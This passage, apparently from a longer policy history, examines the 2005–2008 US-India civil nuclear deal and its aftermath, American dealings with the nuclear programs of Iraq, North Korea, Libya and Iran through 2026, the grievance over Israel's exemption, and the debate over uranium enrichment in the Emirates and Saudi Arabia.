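On July 18, 2005, President George W. Bush offered India the nuclear trade that Congress had ended in 1978. In the White House's *Joint Statement Between President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh*, Bush promised to ask Congress to change American law and to ask other suppliers to change their rules. Singh promised to separate India's civil nuclear plants from its military ones, open the civil ones to IAEA inspection and continue India's moratorium on testing. He did not promise to join the NPT, limit India's arsenal or stop making bomb material. The statement changed no law, but it broke with nearly three decades of American policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bush Promises India Nuclear Cooperation*.

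### The separation plan

In March 2006 the two governments agreed on which plants India would open to inspectors. India had 22 power reactors running or under construction, not counting its experimental breeders, and it offered to put 14 of them under permanent safeguards by 2014. The plan added eight reactors to those India already had to safeguard, because four of the 14 were already under safeguards and the sale terms for two Russian reactors at Kudankulam would have required inspections anyway.

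India kept the other eight off the list, along with its breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume. It also reserved the right to decide whether any future reactor was civil. The plan, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs as *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006), calls the choice of plants "solely an Indian determination". But India agreed that in 2010 it would close CIRUS, the reactor that made the plutonium for its 1974 test.

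Indian negotiators remembered the Tarapur dispute and obtained an American promise to support a reserve of fuel for the lifetime of India's reactors. The United States also promised that if supplies stopped, it would join India in asking countries such as Russia, France and Britain to restore them.

### The Hyde Act

Congress passed the Hyde Act in December 2006. The House had approved its first version by 359 to 68 and the Senate by 85 to 12, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-India Nuclear Cooperation*. The act let the President exempt India from the full-scope safeguards requirement, both in the 123 agreement and in export licensing. He could also waive the penalty for work of "direct significance" to nuclear explosives, and any penalty under section 129 for India's actions before July 18, 2005.

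The President first had to determine that India had met several conditions, including a credible plan to separate its civil and military nuclear facilities, an IAEA safeguards agreement and progress toward an Additional Protocol. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also had to agree by consensus to permit the trade. Because the U.S.-India agreement would lack full-scope safeguards, Congress had to approve it before it could take effect. Another Indian nuclear test would end the waivers.

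The *Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy Cooperation Act of 2006* conflicts with Bush's promise in March of that year to help India find other fuel suppliers. The act makes it American policy to stop other countries from supplying India if the United States has ended its own exports. In his *Statement on Signing the Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy Cooperation Act* (2006), Bush said that approving the act did not mean adopting its statements of policy. India could take some comfort from that, but a later president could still adopt them.

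### India's votes on Iran

India sat on the IAEA's Board of Governors while Congress considered the deal. In September 2005 India voted for the resolution that found Iran in non-compliance, which passed 22 to 1 with 12 abstentions, including Russia and China. In February 2006 India again voted with the majority to report Iran to the Security Council.

Between the two votes, the American ambassador in New Delhi, David Mulford, said publicly that the deal would probably die in Congress if India did not vote against Iran. Indian officials replied that they would decide on the merits. According to The Hindu, Stephen Rademaker, a senior State Department official at the time, later said the votes had been coerced.

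American pressure on India over Iran is well documented, but India had its own reasons to oppose an Iranian bomb. It voted against Iran again in November 2009, when the deal was already in force and Congress could no longer reject it. The Hyde Act made it a goal of American policy to get India's help in isolating Iran and required the President to report on this every year, but it did not make that help a condition for the waivers.

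### The exemption in Vienna

American and Indian negotiators finished the text of the 123 agreement in July 2007. It gave India advance consent to reprocess American fuel in a new plant under safeguards, and it did not mention nuclear tests. Singh's Communist allies in parliament objected to closer ties with Washington and withdrew their support in July 2008. Singh survived a confidence vote, and on August 1 the IAEA's board approved India's safeguards agreement.

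The NSG's 45 members could act only by consensus. Their first meeting on the American proposal ended on August 22 without approval, as RIA Novosti reported in *Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses to approve uranium sales to India* (2008). Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the resistance. They wanted to ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology and to stop trade automatically if India tested again.

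The United States redrafted the text, and Bush and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice telephoned reluctant governments. On September 5 India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly repeated the test moratorium, which gave the holdouts something to cite at home. They dropped their objections the next day. China had raised doubts late in the talks but did not block the decision. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, called the American effort "strong-arm pressure". Any of the six holdouts could have vetoed the exemption, but a small country that did so alone would have had to justify itself to both the United States and India.

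The exemption lets NSG members sell nuclear goods to India's safeguarded civil plants. It mentions the moratorium but does not refer directly to future tests, as Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) notes. Members adopted it "without prejudice to national positions", so each government could decide for itself whether to keep trading after a test. American law was stricter, and the State Department had told Congress in a confidential letter that January that the United States would end cooperation if India tested. A congressman released the letter two days before the final NSG meeting.

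The House approved the agreement on September 27 by 298 to 117, with the same number of votes it had cast to stop the Tarapur fuel in 1980. The Senate approved it on October 1 by 86 to 13. The *Official text of U.S. legislation ratifying civil nuclear deal with India* (2008) set aside the normal review procedure but kept the agreement subject to the Hyde Act. France had already signed a nuclear agreement with India on September 30.

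### What supporters and critics expected

Supporters saw India as a future great power that could balance China. Robert Blackwill, a former American ambassador in New Delhi, asked why Washington should restrain India's missiles and so help China keep a permanent nuclear advantage over a democracy. India had kept its bombs through decades of sanctions, so supporters thought the old policy had failed. They thought it was better to have inspectors in some plants than to keep demanding access to all of them. The U.S. Department of State (2006) stressed that most of India's power reactors and all its future civil ones would come under safeguards.

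They also contrasted India's export record with Pakistan's. India had no equivalent of A. Q. Khan, but the United States had sanctioned two Indian nuclear scientists in 2004 over dealings with Iran.

Critics said the deal rewarded India for refusing to join the NPT. Countries such as South Korea had agreed not to build nuclear weapons and had opened all their nuclear plants to inspection in return for nuclear trade, but India would get the trade and keep its weapons program. The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the NSG's decision a "nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". Critics also doubted that the new inspections would slow the weapons program, because India had listed as civil only plants it did not need for bombs. The supporters' best answer was that the inspections would keep imported material out of weapons, a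 more modest claim than that the deal would bring India into the non-proliferation system.

### The uranium argument

The most concrete objection to the deal was that if India could import fuel for its civil reactors, it could save its own uranium for bombs. Zia Mian and three colleagues estimated in 2006, for the International Panel on Fissile Materials, that India mined about 300 tons of uranium a year, while its reactors and weapons program needed well over 400. It was making up the difference from old stocks. K. Subrahmanyam, an Indian strategist who favored the deal, had recommended using imports this way in December 2005.

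How much difference could this make? Take one of India's standard 220-megawatt heavy-water reactors. It turns about 29% of its heat into electricity, so if it runs at three quarters of capacity, its yearly output of heat in megawatt-days (MWd) is

$$\frac{220}{0.29} \times 0.75 \times 365 \approx 208{,}000 \text{ MWd}.$$

In normal operation, each ton of uranium yields about 7,000 MWd, and the reactor uses about 30 tons a year. To make weapons-grade plutonium, the operators must remove the fuel after about 1,000 MWd per ton, before unwanted plutonium isotopes build up. The reactor then uses about 208 tons a year and produces roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium per MWd, or 187 kg a year. That is close to Mian and his colleagues' upper figure of 200 kg, and enough for more than 35 warheads at 5 kg each.

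| Use | Natural uranium per year |
|---|---|
| The eight 220 MW reactors newly opened to inspectors | about 240 tons |
| The eight power reactors kept off the list (about 2,400 MW) | about 320 tons |
| One 220 MW reactor run for weapons-grade plutonium | about 210 tons, instead of 30 |

Imported fuel for the first group would free more than enough uranium to run one reactor for bombs. But the reactors kept off the list would need more than India's entire 2006 uranium output once all of them were running, and the NSG exemption does not allow imports for them. India could therefore spare uranium for weapons only if it mined more or generated less electricity. The deal reduced how much electricity India would lose if it diverted uranium to weapons.

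Ashley Tellis of the Carnegie Endowment, who advised the Bush administration on the deal, replied that India had never been short of uranium in the ground. He put its reserves at about 78,000 tons and the lifetime needs of its existing reactors and weapons program at about 15,000. In his view, India could already have built a far larger arsenal and had chosen not to. He was right about the reserves, but at least in those years India was not mining enough uranium to fuel its reactors. In 2008 its power reactors were running at only about half their capacity for lack of fuel, a shortage the deal relieved.

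### Warheads and plutonium since 2008

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that India had 60 to 70 warheads at the beginning of 2008 and about 180 at the beginning of 2025. Over the same period, its estimate for Pakistan, which had no such deal, rose from about 60 to 170. The growth of India's arsenal therefore does not by itself show that the critics were right.

Estimates of India's weapons-grade plutonium have grown more slowly, from about 500 kg in 2006 to about 700 kg in the early 2020s. India's main military reactor, Dhruva, could have produced the whole increase, so nothing in the estimates suggests that India has used power reactors to make plutonium for bombs. But this is weak evidence, because analysts base the estimates largely on assumptions about Dhruva and would not count plutonium from a power reactor that India secretly ran for weapons.

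The US government may know more than is public. The Hyde Act requires the President to give Congress yearly estimates of how much Indian uranium goes into weapons, how fast India is making them and whether imported uranium has affected that rate. The President may put these estimates in a classified annex.

India had promised to support a treaty to end the production of bomb material, but the deal did nothing to bring one about. Pakistan has blocked negotiations since 2009, partly because it says the deal lets India build up its stocks of this material.

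### No American reactors

U.S. companies had expected to build reactors in India, but by late 2026 they had built none. In 2010 the Indian parliament passed a liability law that let a plant's operator recover damages from a supplier whose defective equipment caused an accident. Most countries put all liability on the operator. Indian legislators remembered the 1984 gas leak at an American-owned pesticide plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands of people, and thought the company had paid too little.

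Maria Korsnick, head of the American industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, blames the liability problem for 20 years without significant progress, according to The Tribune's *SHANTI Act has opened door for new day*. Liability was probably the main obstacle, but the American reactor maker Westinghouse also went bankrupt in 2017, and a French plan for six very large reactors at Jaitapur met protests and disputes over cost.

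Washington spent three years changing the rules on nuclear trade with India, but its competitors won most of the business. Russia's state company, Rosatom, is the only foreign firm building a nuclear plant in India, with two reactors running at Kudankulam and four more under way, according to *India's Nuclear Surge* (Indian Defense News, 2026). A state-owned company can take risks that private shareholders would refuse. India also gained access to uranium from Kazakhstan, Canada and Australia (Kumar, *Can the Shanti Act kickstart India's nuclear renaissance?*, 2026).

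In December 2025 India replaced the 2010 law with the SHANTI Act, which also lets private companies build and run nuclear plants. Suppliers are now liable only if they accept liability in a contract, according to Jiji Press's *Little Progress Seen in Japan's Nuclear Plant Exports to India* (2026). Draft rules that the government published on August 14, 2026 would require a foreign design to have approval in its home country and already be operating somewhere, according to World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* (2026). Westinghouse's AP1000 should qualify, since it runs in China and in the state of Georgia.

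Westinghouse hopes to have 18 reactors in India by 2047, but it is still only discussing the first six, at Kovvada on the east coast, according to Business Today's *Westinghouse plans 18 nuclear power plants in India by 2047*. Korsnick told Singh in *US nuclear industry to closely follow SHANTI Act implementation in India* that companies would look closely at contract terms, insurance and how India settles disputes.

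### China, Pakistan and the closed door of the NSG

The record is better on China, which Bush's supporters had cared about more than reactor sales. India bought almost no American arms before 2008 and had ordered about $20 billion worth by 2020. It holds naval exercises with the United States, Japan and Australia. But it has not become an ally. It still buys Russian weapons and oil, and in August 2025 President Donald Trump put an extra tariff on Indian goods because of the oil. The nuclear deal removed an old grievance and made closer ties easier, though India's border clashes with China in 2020 probably did at least as much to bring India and the United States together.

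China responded by selling Pakistan more reactors. Before joining the NSG in 2004, China had agreed to build two at Chashma. After the Indian exemption, it agreed to build two more there and claimed its earlier commitments covered them. Washington disagreed but could not stop the sale. China then built two much larger reactors near Karachi, which began operating in 2021 and 2022, and started work on a fifth at Chashma at the end of 2024. China might have made these sales anyway, since its nuclear cooperation with Pakistan was decades old. But the United States had just obtained an exemption for its own partner, so its objections carried less weight. The Chinese-built plants are under IAEA safeguards.

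In 2010 President Barack Obama announced that he would support India's membership of the NSG. India applied in May 2016, and Pakistan applied a week later. China said that the group first had to agree on common terms for countries outside the NPT, and several other members also wanted such terms. India was still seeking membership in June 2026, when Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to Indian membership, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms*.

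American pressure persuaded six small countries in 2008, but it has not persuaded China. India can already buy reactors and uranium, so joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group would mainly bring it status and a say in the group's rules rather than more trade. Membership would also let India veto Pakistan's application.

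## Adversaries under attack and Israel's exemption, 1981–2026

While the United States was making allowances for Pakistan and India, it confronted nuclear programs in Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran. It used sanctions and force against these adversaries but made large concessions to some of them. All four had joined the NPT, so Washington could accuse them of breaking their treaty commitments.

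### Iraq

In June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad. The Reagan administration joined the rest of the UN Security Council in voting for a resolution that condemned the raid, and it briefly delayed a delivery of F-16s to Israel. The resolution also called on Israel to put its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards, which Israel has never done. Iraq responded to the raid with a much larger secret program to enrich uranium, so the attack may have sped up its effort to build a bomb.

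Washington paid little attention to Iraq's nuclear program because it wanted Iraq to hold out against Iran in the war of 1980–1988. It gave Iraq intelligence and farm credits. In October 1989 President George H. W. Bush ordered officials to seek better relations with Baghdad, though he threatened sanctions if Iraq violated nuclear safeguards. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait ended that policy ten months later.

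American aircraft bombed Iraqi nuclear sites during the 1991 Gulf War. UN inspectors then discovered enrichment plants that American intelligence had missed, and they dismantled the program. After Iraq obstructed inspectors, the United States bombed it again in December 1998. The United States invaded in 2003, claiming that Iraq had revived its nuclear work. American investigators concluded the next year that the program had ended in 1991.

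### Bargains with North Korea and Libya

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors check its nuclear material until 1992. The inspectors soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. The fuel contained enough plutonium for about five bombs, and the Pentagon prepared plans to bomb the site. Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and made a settlement possible.

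Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze the reactor and its reprocessing plant. The United States promised 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year, steps toward normal relations, and two power reactors worth more than $4 billion, for which South Korea and Japan would mostly pay. In 1975 South Korea, an ally, had faced losing a reactor loan over a reprocessing plant it had not yet built. North Korea got a far better offer because it already had the plutonium and could start a war that would devastate Seoul.

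The freeze stopped plutonium production for eight years, but the promised reactors fell far behind schedule, and North Korea secretly acquired enrichment technology. After American officials confronted it about this in 2002, the George W. Bush administration halted oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. President Donald Trump met its leader, Kim Jong Un, three times in 2018 and 2019 but did not get him to disarm.

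Libya's bargain of December 2003 went better at first. Washington lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. Muammar Gaddafi probably had more than one motive for giving up his program. Bush's supporters said the invasion of Iraq had frightened him into it, but Libya had already offered to give up chemical weapons in secret talks in 1999, when sanctions were hurting its economy. The United States did not promise to protect his government, and in 2011 American and allied aircraft attacked his forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him. North Korea's foreign ministry said the 2003 bargain had been a way to disarm Libya before attacking it.

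### Iran and the limit of 3.67%

George W. Bush had demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether. Iran had fewer than 200 centrifuges installed in 2003 and about 19,000 by 2013. President Barack Obama tightened sanctions but gave up the demand for zero enrichment, and in July 2015 Iran signed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States and five other powers.

The agreement limited Iran's enrichment to 3.67% and its stockpile of enriched uranium hexafluoride to 300 kg, both for 15 years. Iran also shipped out most of its enriched uranium and applied the Additional Protocol. American officials calculated that Iran would need at least a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

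Critics of the deal disliked its expiry dates and its lack of limits on Iran's missiles. Trump withdrew in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly verified Iran's compliance. Iran stayed within the limits for another year and then began to exceed them. In 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and started enriching uranium to 60%. President Joe Biden tried to revive the agreement but failed.

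| | Limit under the 2015 agreement | IAEA estimate for June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | 3.67% | 60% |
| Stock at that level | 203 kg of uranium (in 300 kg of hexafluoride) | 441 kg of uranium |
| Share of the work toward 90% already done | 64% | 98% |
| Yield if enriched to 90% | 7.6 kg, about a quarter of a bomb's worth | 290 kg, about ten bombs' worth |

(The last two rows assume waste at 0.3% and count 28 kg of 90% uranium as one bomb's worth, which is roughly the IAEA's yardstick.)

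Iran abandoned the limits because the United States had withdrawn from the agreement, but it had no civil use for 60% uranium, since its power station runs on low-enriched fuel. It probably wanted leverage in negotiating a new agreement, or a shorter route to a bomb if it decided to build one.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, although American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet that weekend. On June 22, American bombers struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Trump said the strikes had obliterated the enrichment program. The damage was severe, but Iran then kept inspectors away from the bombed sites, so the inspectors could not establish what had happened to the uranium Iran had enriched to 60%.

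Britain, France and Germany restored the UN's earlier sanctions that September. The 2015 agreement allowed any participant to start a 30-day countdown, after which the sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China therefore couldn't veto their return, but they declared the process invalid and refused to recognise the sanctions.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. Chellaney describes regime change as an explicit aim. Iran struck back at Israel and at Gulf states with American bases. Its UN envoy, quoted in ABNA24's *Iran's UN envoy criticizes Western double standards over nuclear non-proliferation*, said the attacks had killed more than 5,000 Iranians, including the supreme leader.

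Trump announced a naval blockade of Iranian ports on April 13. ABC News' *A history of Iran's nuclear program and tensions with the US* (2026) reported an interim deal in mid-June to end the war and reopen the Strait of Hormuz. On June 21, Vice President JD Vance's delegation was in Switzerland to work out the details, according to WTOP News' *The Latest* (2026). The truce soon broke down. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, later said fighting had resumed 15 days after the agreement. Washington, which had suspended the blockade on June 18, resumed it on July 13, according to Эксперт's *Трамп отказывается от сделки с Ираном, а Тегеран готовится прорвать блокаду США*, a Russian report that also describes limited exchanges of strikes in October and November.

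By November the main dispute was again over uranium. Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’* reported that Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched stock and not resume enrichment. Araghchi said keeping the material in Iran was a red line but thought a fair solution was possible (The Korea Times' *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable* (2026)). On December 1 Trump said the United States no longer wanted an agreement "in any way, shape or form". He also said he was not seeking regime change.

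International Business Times UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'* describes the economic effects. Consumer prices in Iran were 88.7% higher in October than a year earlier. Gulf producers were exporting about 80% as much oil as before the war, much of it in American-protected convoys. Iran threatened to stop those exports if the blockade continued. Qatar was still trying to restart talks. According to Associated Press reporting in Asharq Al-Awsat's *ترمب*, Washington had dissuaded Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu from a new strike, but Netanyahu's office called the story false.

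The bombing destroyed plants that the 2015 agreement had left standing, so Iran's capacity to enrich more uranium is probably much smaller. But the agreement had moved most of Iran's enriched uranium out of the country under inspection. After two bombing campaigns and more than 200 days of blockade, the United States had not secured the same removal of Iran's later stock, which was far more dangerous.

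### Which programs the United States attacks

Bélanger (2018), in *The Reputation for Restraint*, concludes that the United States reserves preventive attacks on nuclear programs for adversaries, because it does not see an ally's bomb as a threat to its existence. His three longest case studies cover China in the 1960s, Pakistan under Carter and Reagan, and North Korea from Reagan to George W. Bush. He compares them with shorter studies of the Soviet Union, Britain, Israel, Iran and Iraq.

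By his count, the United States had made only two such attacks in peacetime, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the invasion in 2003. Most adversaries escaped attack too. Bélanger attributes this to debates inside the American government, in which opponents of a strike point to the other state's record of restraint. If they persuade their colleagues that that state will behave cautiously with a bomb, an attack becomes much less likely.

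Two attacks on one country are weak evidence for a general rule, especially since Iraq had no active nuclear program when either attack took place. The strikes on Iran fit the rule and add a second country. The rule is also partly true by definition, because a government that Washington is willing to bomb is not a friend. Pakistan is a better test, since it was a partner with a bomb program. Bélanger examines talk within the Carter administration of attacking Pakistan, but no attack followed.

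His account of restraint fits North Korea less well, since by 1994 it had done little to earn a reputation for caution. The danger to Seoul is a simpler explanation. Columbus Free Press' *Divergent American Hegemonic Responses to Nuclear Ambitions*, an opinion article, adds that South Korea and Japan mostly wanted stability, while Israel pressed Washington to act against Iran. Friendly states thus influenced whether adversaries came under attack, but Washington did not always do what Israel asked. In 2007 George W. Bush refused Israel's request to bomb a secret Syrian reactor, partly because American intelligence had found no associated weapons program. Israel then carried out the attack itself and destroyed the reactor.

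### The grievance over Israel

Egypt ratified the NPT in 1981. Its government argues that Egypt gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections while Israel did neither, and that Washington, which accepted Israel's arsenal in 1969, has protected it ever since. The Arab League has made the same complaint for decades. Iran's complaint is harsher because two nuclear-armed states, Israel and the United States, have bombed its safeguarded plants. Its envoy told a UN conference in November 2026 that countries which demand Iranian cooperation with the IAEA will not even condemn the attacks.

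In 1995 the NPT's members had to decide whether to make the treaty permanent. Arab states were reluctant to agree while Israel stayed outside it. The United States, Britain and Russia therefore sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the members adopted it along with the treaty's indefinite extension. Arab governments regard the resolution as a condition for accepting the extension. By 2000 every state in the region except Israel had joined the treaty, as Egypt recalled in a submission published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

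Nabil Fahmy, a former Egyptian foreign minister, told Nosenko (2026, *The Middle East and the NPT*) that the three sponsors never pursued the resolution seriously. He said that he and others were "very, very frustrated", but he also held the region's governments responsible.

### From the 2010 plan to the UN conferences

The NPT review conference of 2010 asked the sponsors and the UN Secretary-General to convene a regional conference on the zone in 2012. The Obama administration accepted the plan but regretted that the review conference's final document singled out Israel. In November 2012 the United States announced that the regional conference could not take place, citing conditions in the region and disagreement over its terms. Egypt walked out of an NPT meeting in protest the following April. Israeli diplomats attended informal talks with Arab officials in Switzerland in 2013 and 2014,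 but the two sides could not agree on an agenda because Israel wanted to discuss regional security in general and Egypt wanted to concentrate on weapons.

At the 2015 review conference, Egypt and other Arab states supported a text that would have required the Secretary-General to convene the meeting by March 2016, whether or not Israel had agreed to the terms. The United States, Britain and Canada rejected the text, and the conference ended without a final document. American officials objected that the deadline was arbitrary. They had a practical point, because a zone treaty without Israel would leave the region's only nuclear arsenal untouched. But requiring Israel's consent even to begin talks also lets Israel postpone the subject indefinitely.

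Arab states then turned to the UN General Assembly, where they did not need consensus. In 2018 the Assembly decided to hold a conference every year until the participants write a treaty. The United States and Israel voted against the decision and have stayed away since the first session in 2019. The United Nations (2026) report on the November 2025 session lists 22 members and four observers: China, France, Russia and Britain. UNIDIR's *Middle East WMD-Free Zone Documents Depository* records that Egypt appealed to Israel at that session to attend and gave an assurance that the conference does not target any state.

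*Oman pushes for Middle East free of nuclear weapons* (Tridwip, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a conference committee was discussing how a treaty might be structured and enforced. At the session that November, Russia's envoy, Mikhail Ulyanov, said that America's absence was regrettable but made no practical difference, but that the conference could not fully achieve its aims without Israel (Javan Online's *روسیه* (2026)).

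### The 2026 review conference

In May 2026 an NPT review conference again failed over the Middle East, this time in a dispute about Iran. (The 2022 conference had failed because of Russia's war in Ukraine.) The first draft gave the 1995 resolution its own section, according to *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy 2026), and the final draft still had a section on the Middle East. The American representative said his delegation would have accepted the final draft.

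*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused to be singled out in the draft, and it wanted the conference to condemn the American and Israeli attacks. An early draft had expressed concern about the attacks, but the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, removed the reference. Some delegations said that bombing safeguarded sites violated the treaty's principles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*.

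Viet decided not to put the final draft to a decision, so neither country had to formally block it. The American representative blamed Iran and called it a "prolific Treaty violator", according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Viet had also deleted a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected, so Washington was not alone in protecting a friend from criticism.

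Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, thinks that disputes other than the American-Iranian quarrel could also have blocked the text. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious talks on disarmament. Arab governments did not side with Iran either. The UAE Mission to the UN recorded its "strongest objection" to Iran's election as a conference vice president.

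### Replies to the grievance

American and Israeli officials answer that Israel never joined the NPT and therefore broke no promise, whereas Iran joined, obtained civil nuclear help as a member, and hid enrichment work from inspectors. This is a good reply to the charge that the IAEA applies its rules unequally, because the agency can enforce only the agreements a state has signed. It does not explain why the United States arms Israel, which is outside the treaty, but bombs Iran, which is a member, since the NPT does not authorise attacks on members that violate it.

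Chellaney argues that the demand for zero enrichment also goes beyond the treaty, and notes that Germany, Japan and Brazil enrich uranium but have no nuclear weapons. He overstates what the treaty says, since it does not mention enrichment and makes the right to peaceful nuclear energy conditional on not seeking a bomb. Still, American policy toward Iran in 2026 is stricter than both the treaty and the policy of 2015.

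The other main reply is that Iran poses a greater threat than Israel. Iranian leaders have called for Israel's disappearance and have armed groups that attack it. Israel has had nuclear weapons for nearly 60 years without openly testing or using one, and its supporters regard them as a last defence against larger neighbours. This explains why Washington fears an Iranian bomb more than an Israeli one. The argument is less persuasive in Cairo, because Egypt has kept its peace treaty with Israel since 1979 but has seen no progress on the zone in return for its restraint.

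### What the grievance has changed

Israel's exemption has had its clearest effects on diplomacy. It led to the 1995 resolution, contributed to the failure of the 2015 conference, and shaped votes on Iran. In February 2006 Egypt voted to report Iran to the Security Council after the measure's sponsors added a reference to a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Washington had resisted the wording but accepted it to get the vote. Direct attempts to censure Israel have been less successful. Arab states narrowly won a vote on Israel's nuclear capabilities at the IAEA's General Conference in 2009, but lost a similar one in 2015 by 61 to 43.

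Egypt also refuses to sign the Additional Protocol, and its officials say that it will not accept further obligations while Israel has none. Inspectors therefore have less access in the most populous Arab country than the protocol would give them. Jordan, Kuwait, Morocco and the Emirates have the same complaint about Israel but have all brought the protocol into force, so Egypt is choosing to refuse and using the grievance to help justify its choice.

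The evidence that Israel's exemption has caused weapons programs is weaker. Captured Iraqi records show that Saddam Hussein hoped a bomb would let Arab armies fight Israel without fearing its nuclear weapons. But he was reacting to the arsenal itself, and would have had the same motive if Washington had opposed it. Iran revived its nuclear program in the 1980s during a war with Iraq, which was attacking it with chemical weapons. Egypt, which has the oldest grievance, has not built a bomb.

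The attacks on Iran have made the complaint matter more in practice. On June 10, 2026, the IAEA's board demanded access to Iran's nuclear sites and an account of its near-weapons-grade uranium, but did not refer Iran to the Security Council (Ynetnews, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*, 2026). In November Iran's mission to the agency replied that normal inspections "cannot and will not resume" in such circumstances, and complained that the board includes the country that attacked it (Tabnak, *Iran lashes out at IAEA BoG resolutions, rejects inspection*). Iran had other reasons to hide its uranium, but the bombing gave it an argument for doing so that it lacked in 2015.

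## Enrichment in the Gulf: the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, 2009–2026

The United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium in its 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, while Iran was adding centrifuges. American officials then presented the agreement as a model, but Saudi Arabia refused to follow it for more than a decade. In July 2026, during its war with Iran, the United States signed an agreement that could lead to an enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia.

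### What the Emirates gave up

President George W. Bush approved a first version of the Emirati agreement on January 15, 2009, five days before he left office, according to the Federal Register's *Proposed Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009). The Obama administration renegotiated it, turning an Emirati policy statement on enrichment and reprocessing into a binding obligation. Under the resulting terms, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the United States may end cooperation if the Emirates "possesses sensitive nuclear facilities within its territory" or does any work there related to enrichment or reprocessing. The ban covers all such work, even with equipment and uranium from other countries. The Emirates also had to bring an Additional Protocol into force before receiving American nuclear exports.

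The Emirates gave up little that it wanted at the time. Its government had already published a policy in April 2008 of buying fuel abroad, and it had no enrichment program to close. It wanted reactors quickly, and it needed Washington's cooperation even to buy them from other countries. The four it ordered from South Korea in December 2009 use a design that includes American technology.

The Emirates also had to win over critics in Congress. A. Q. Khan's network had done much of its business in Dubai, and in 2006 an outcry in Congress had made a Dubai company give up its plan to run terminals at American ports. Renouncing enrichment set the country apart from Iran, and Congress let the agreement take effect. The Emirates' four reactors now run on imported fuel.

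The Emirates accepted stricter terms than their neighbours might get, and in return obtained an equal-terms clause. An agreed minute to the 2009 agreement provides that the agreement's terms "shall be no less favorable in scope and effect" than those of other American agreements in the Middle East. If a neighbour gets better terms, the United States must consult the Emirates, at their request, about amending the agreement to match.

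Washington did not apply the gold standard consistently. Taiwan, which had been under American pressure over reprocessing since the 1970s, accepted a similar ban in 2014. In its agreement that year, Vietnam stated only that it intended to rely on the market for fuel. Jordan refused to make a binding renunciation and got no agreement.

### Talks with Riyadh

Saudi Arabia's position was at first close to that of the Emirates. In a 2008 memorandum of understanding with the United States, it stated its intent "to rely on existing international markets for nuclear fuel services" as an alternative to enriching and reprocessing. The memorandum was not binding, and Saudi Arabia later changed its position. In 2019 its energy minister said he wanted "the full cycle", from mining uranium to enriching it.

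The economic case for Saudi enrichment is weak. Saudi Arabia plans two large power reactors, and the fuel for them is available abroad. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency judged in a joint publication that some Saudi uranium deposits would be "severely uneconomic" to mine. The weak economic case does not prove a military purpose, since governments also want enrichment for prestige or in case a supplier cuts them off.

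Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman gave a more direct reason for suspicion in March 2018, when he told CBS that Saudi Arabia did not want a nuclear bomb, but that if Iran developed one, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". In September 2023 he said that if Iran got a bomb, "we have to get one". Both statements were conditional, and he may have meant them partly to make Washington work harder against Iran. Park Chung-hee had made a similar public threat in 1975, when he said that South Korea would need its own bomb if it lost American protection. But Park had a secret weapons program, whereas the Arms Control Association finds no evidence of illicit Saudi nuclear work.

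The Obama administration sought a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia in 2012, and the first Trump administration tried again in 2018. Both efforts stalled over enrichment, reprocessing and the Additional Protocol. Congress also favored strict terms. Marco Rubio, then a senator, and Senator Edward Markey wrote a bill that would have required Riyadh to give up enrichment and reprocessing and adopt the Additional Protocol. The bill failed, but from fiscal year 2020 to 2025 Congress restricted Export-Import Bank support for nuclear sales to Saudi Arabia unless it met similar conditions. This threat was weaker than the 1975 threat to withhold the bank's loan to South Korea, because Saudi Arabia could pay for reactors itself.

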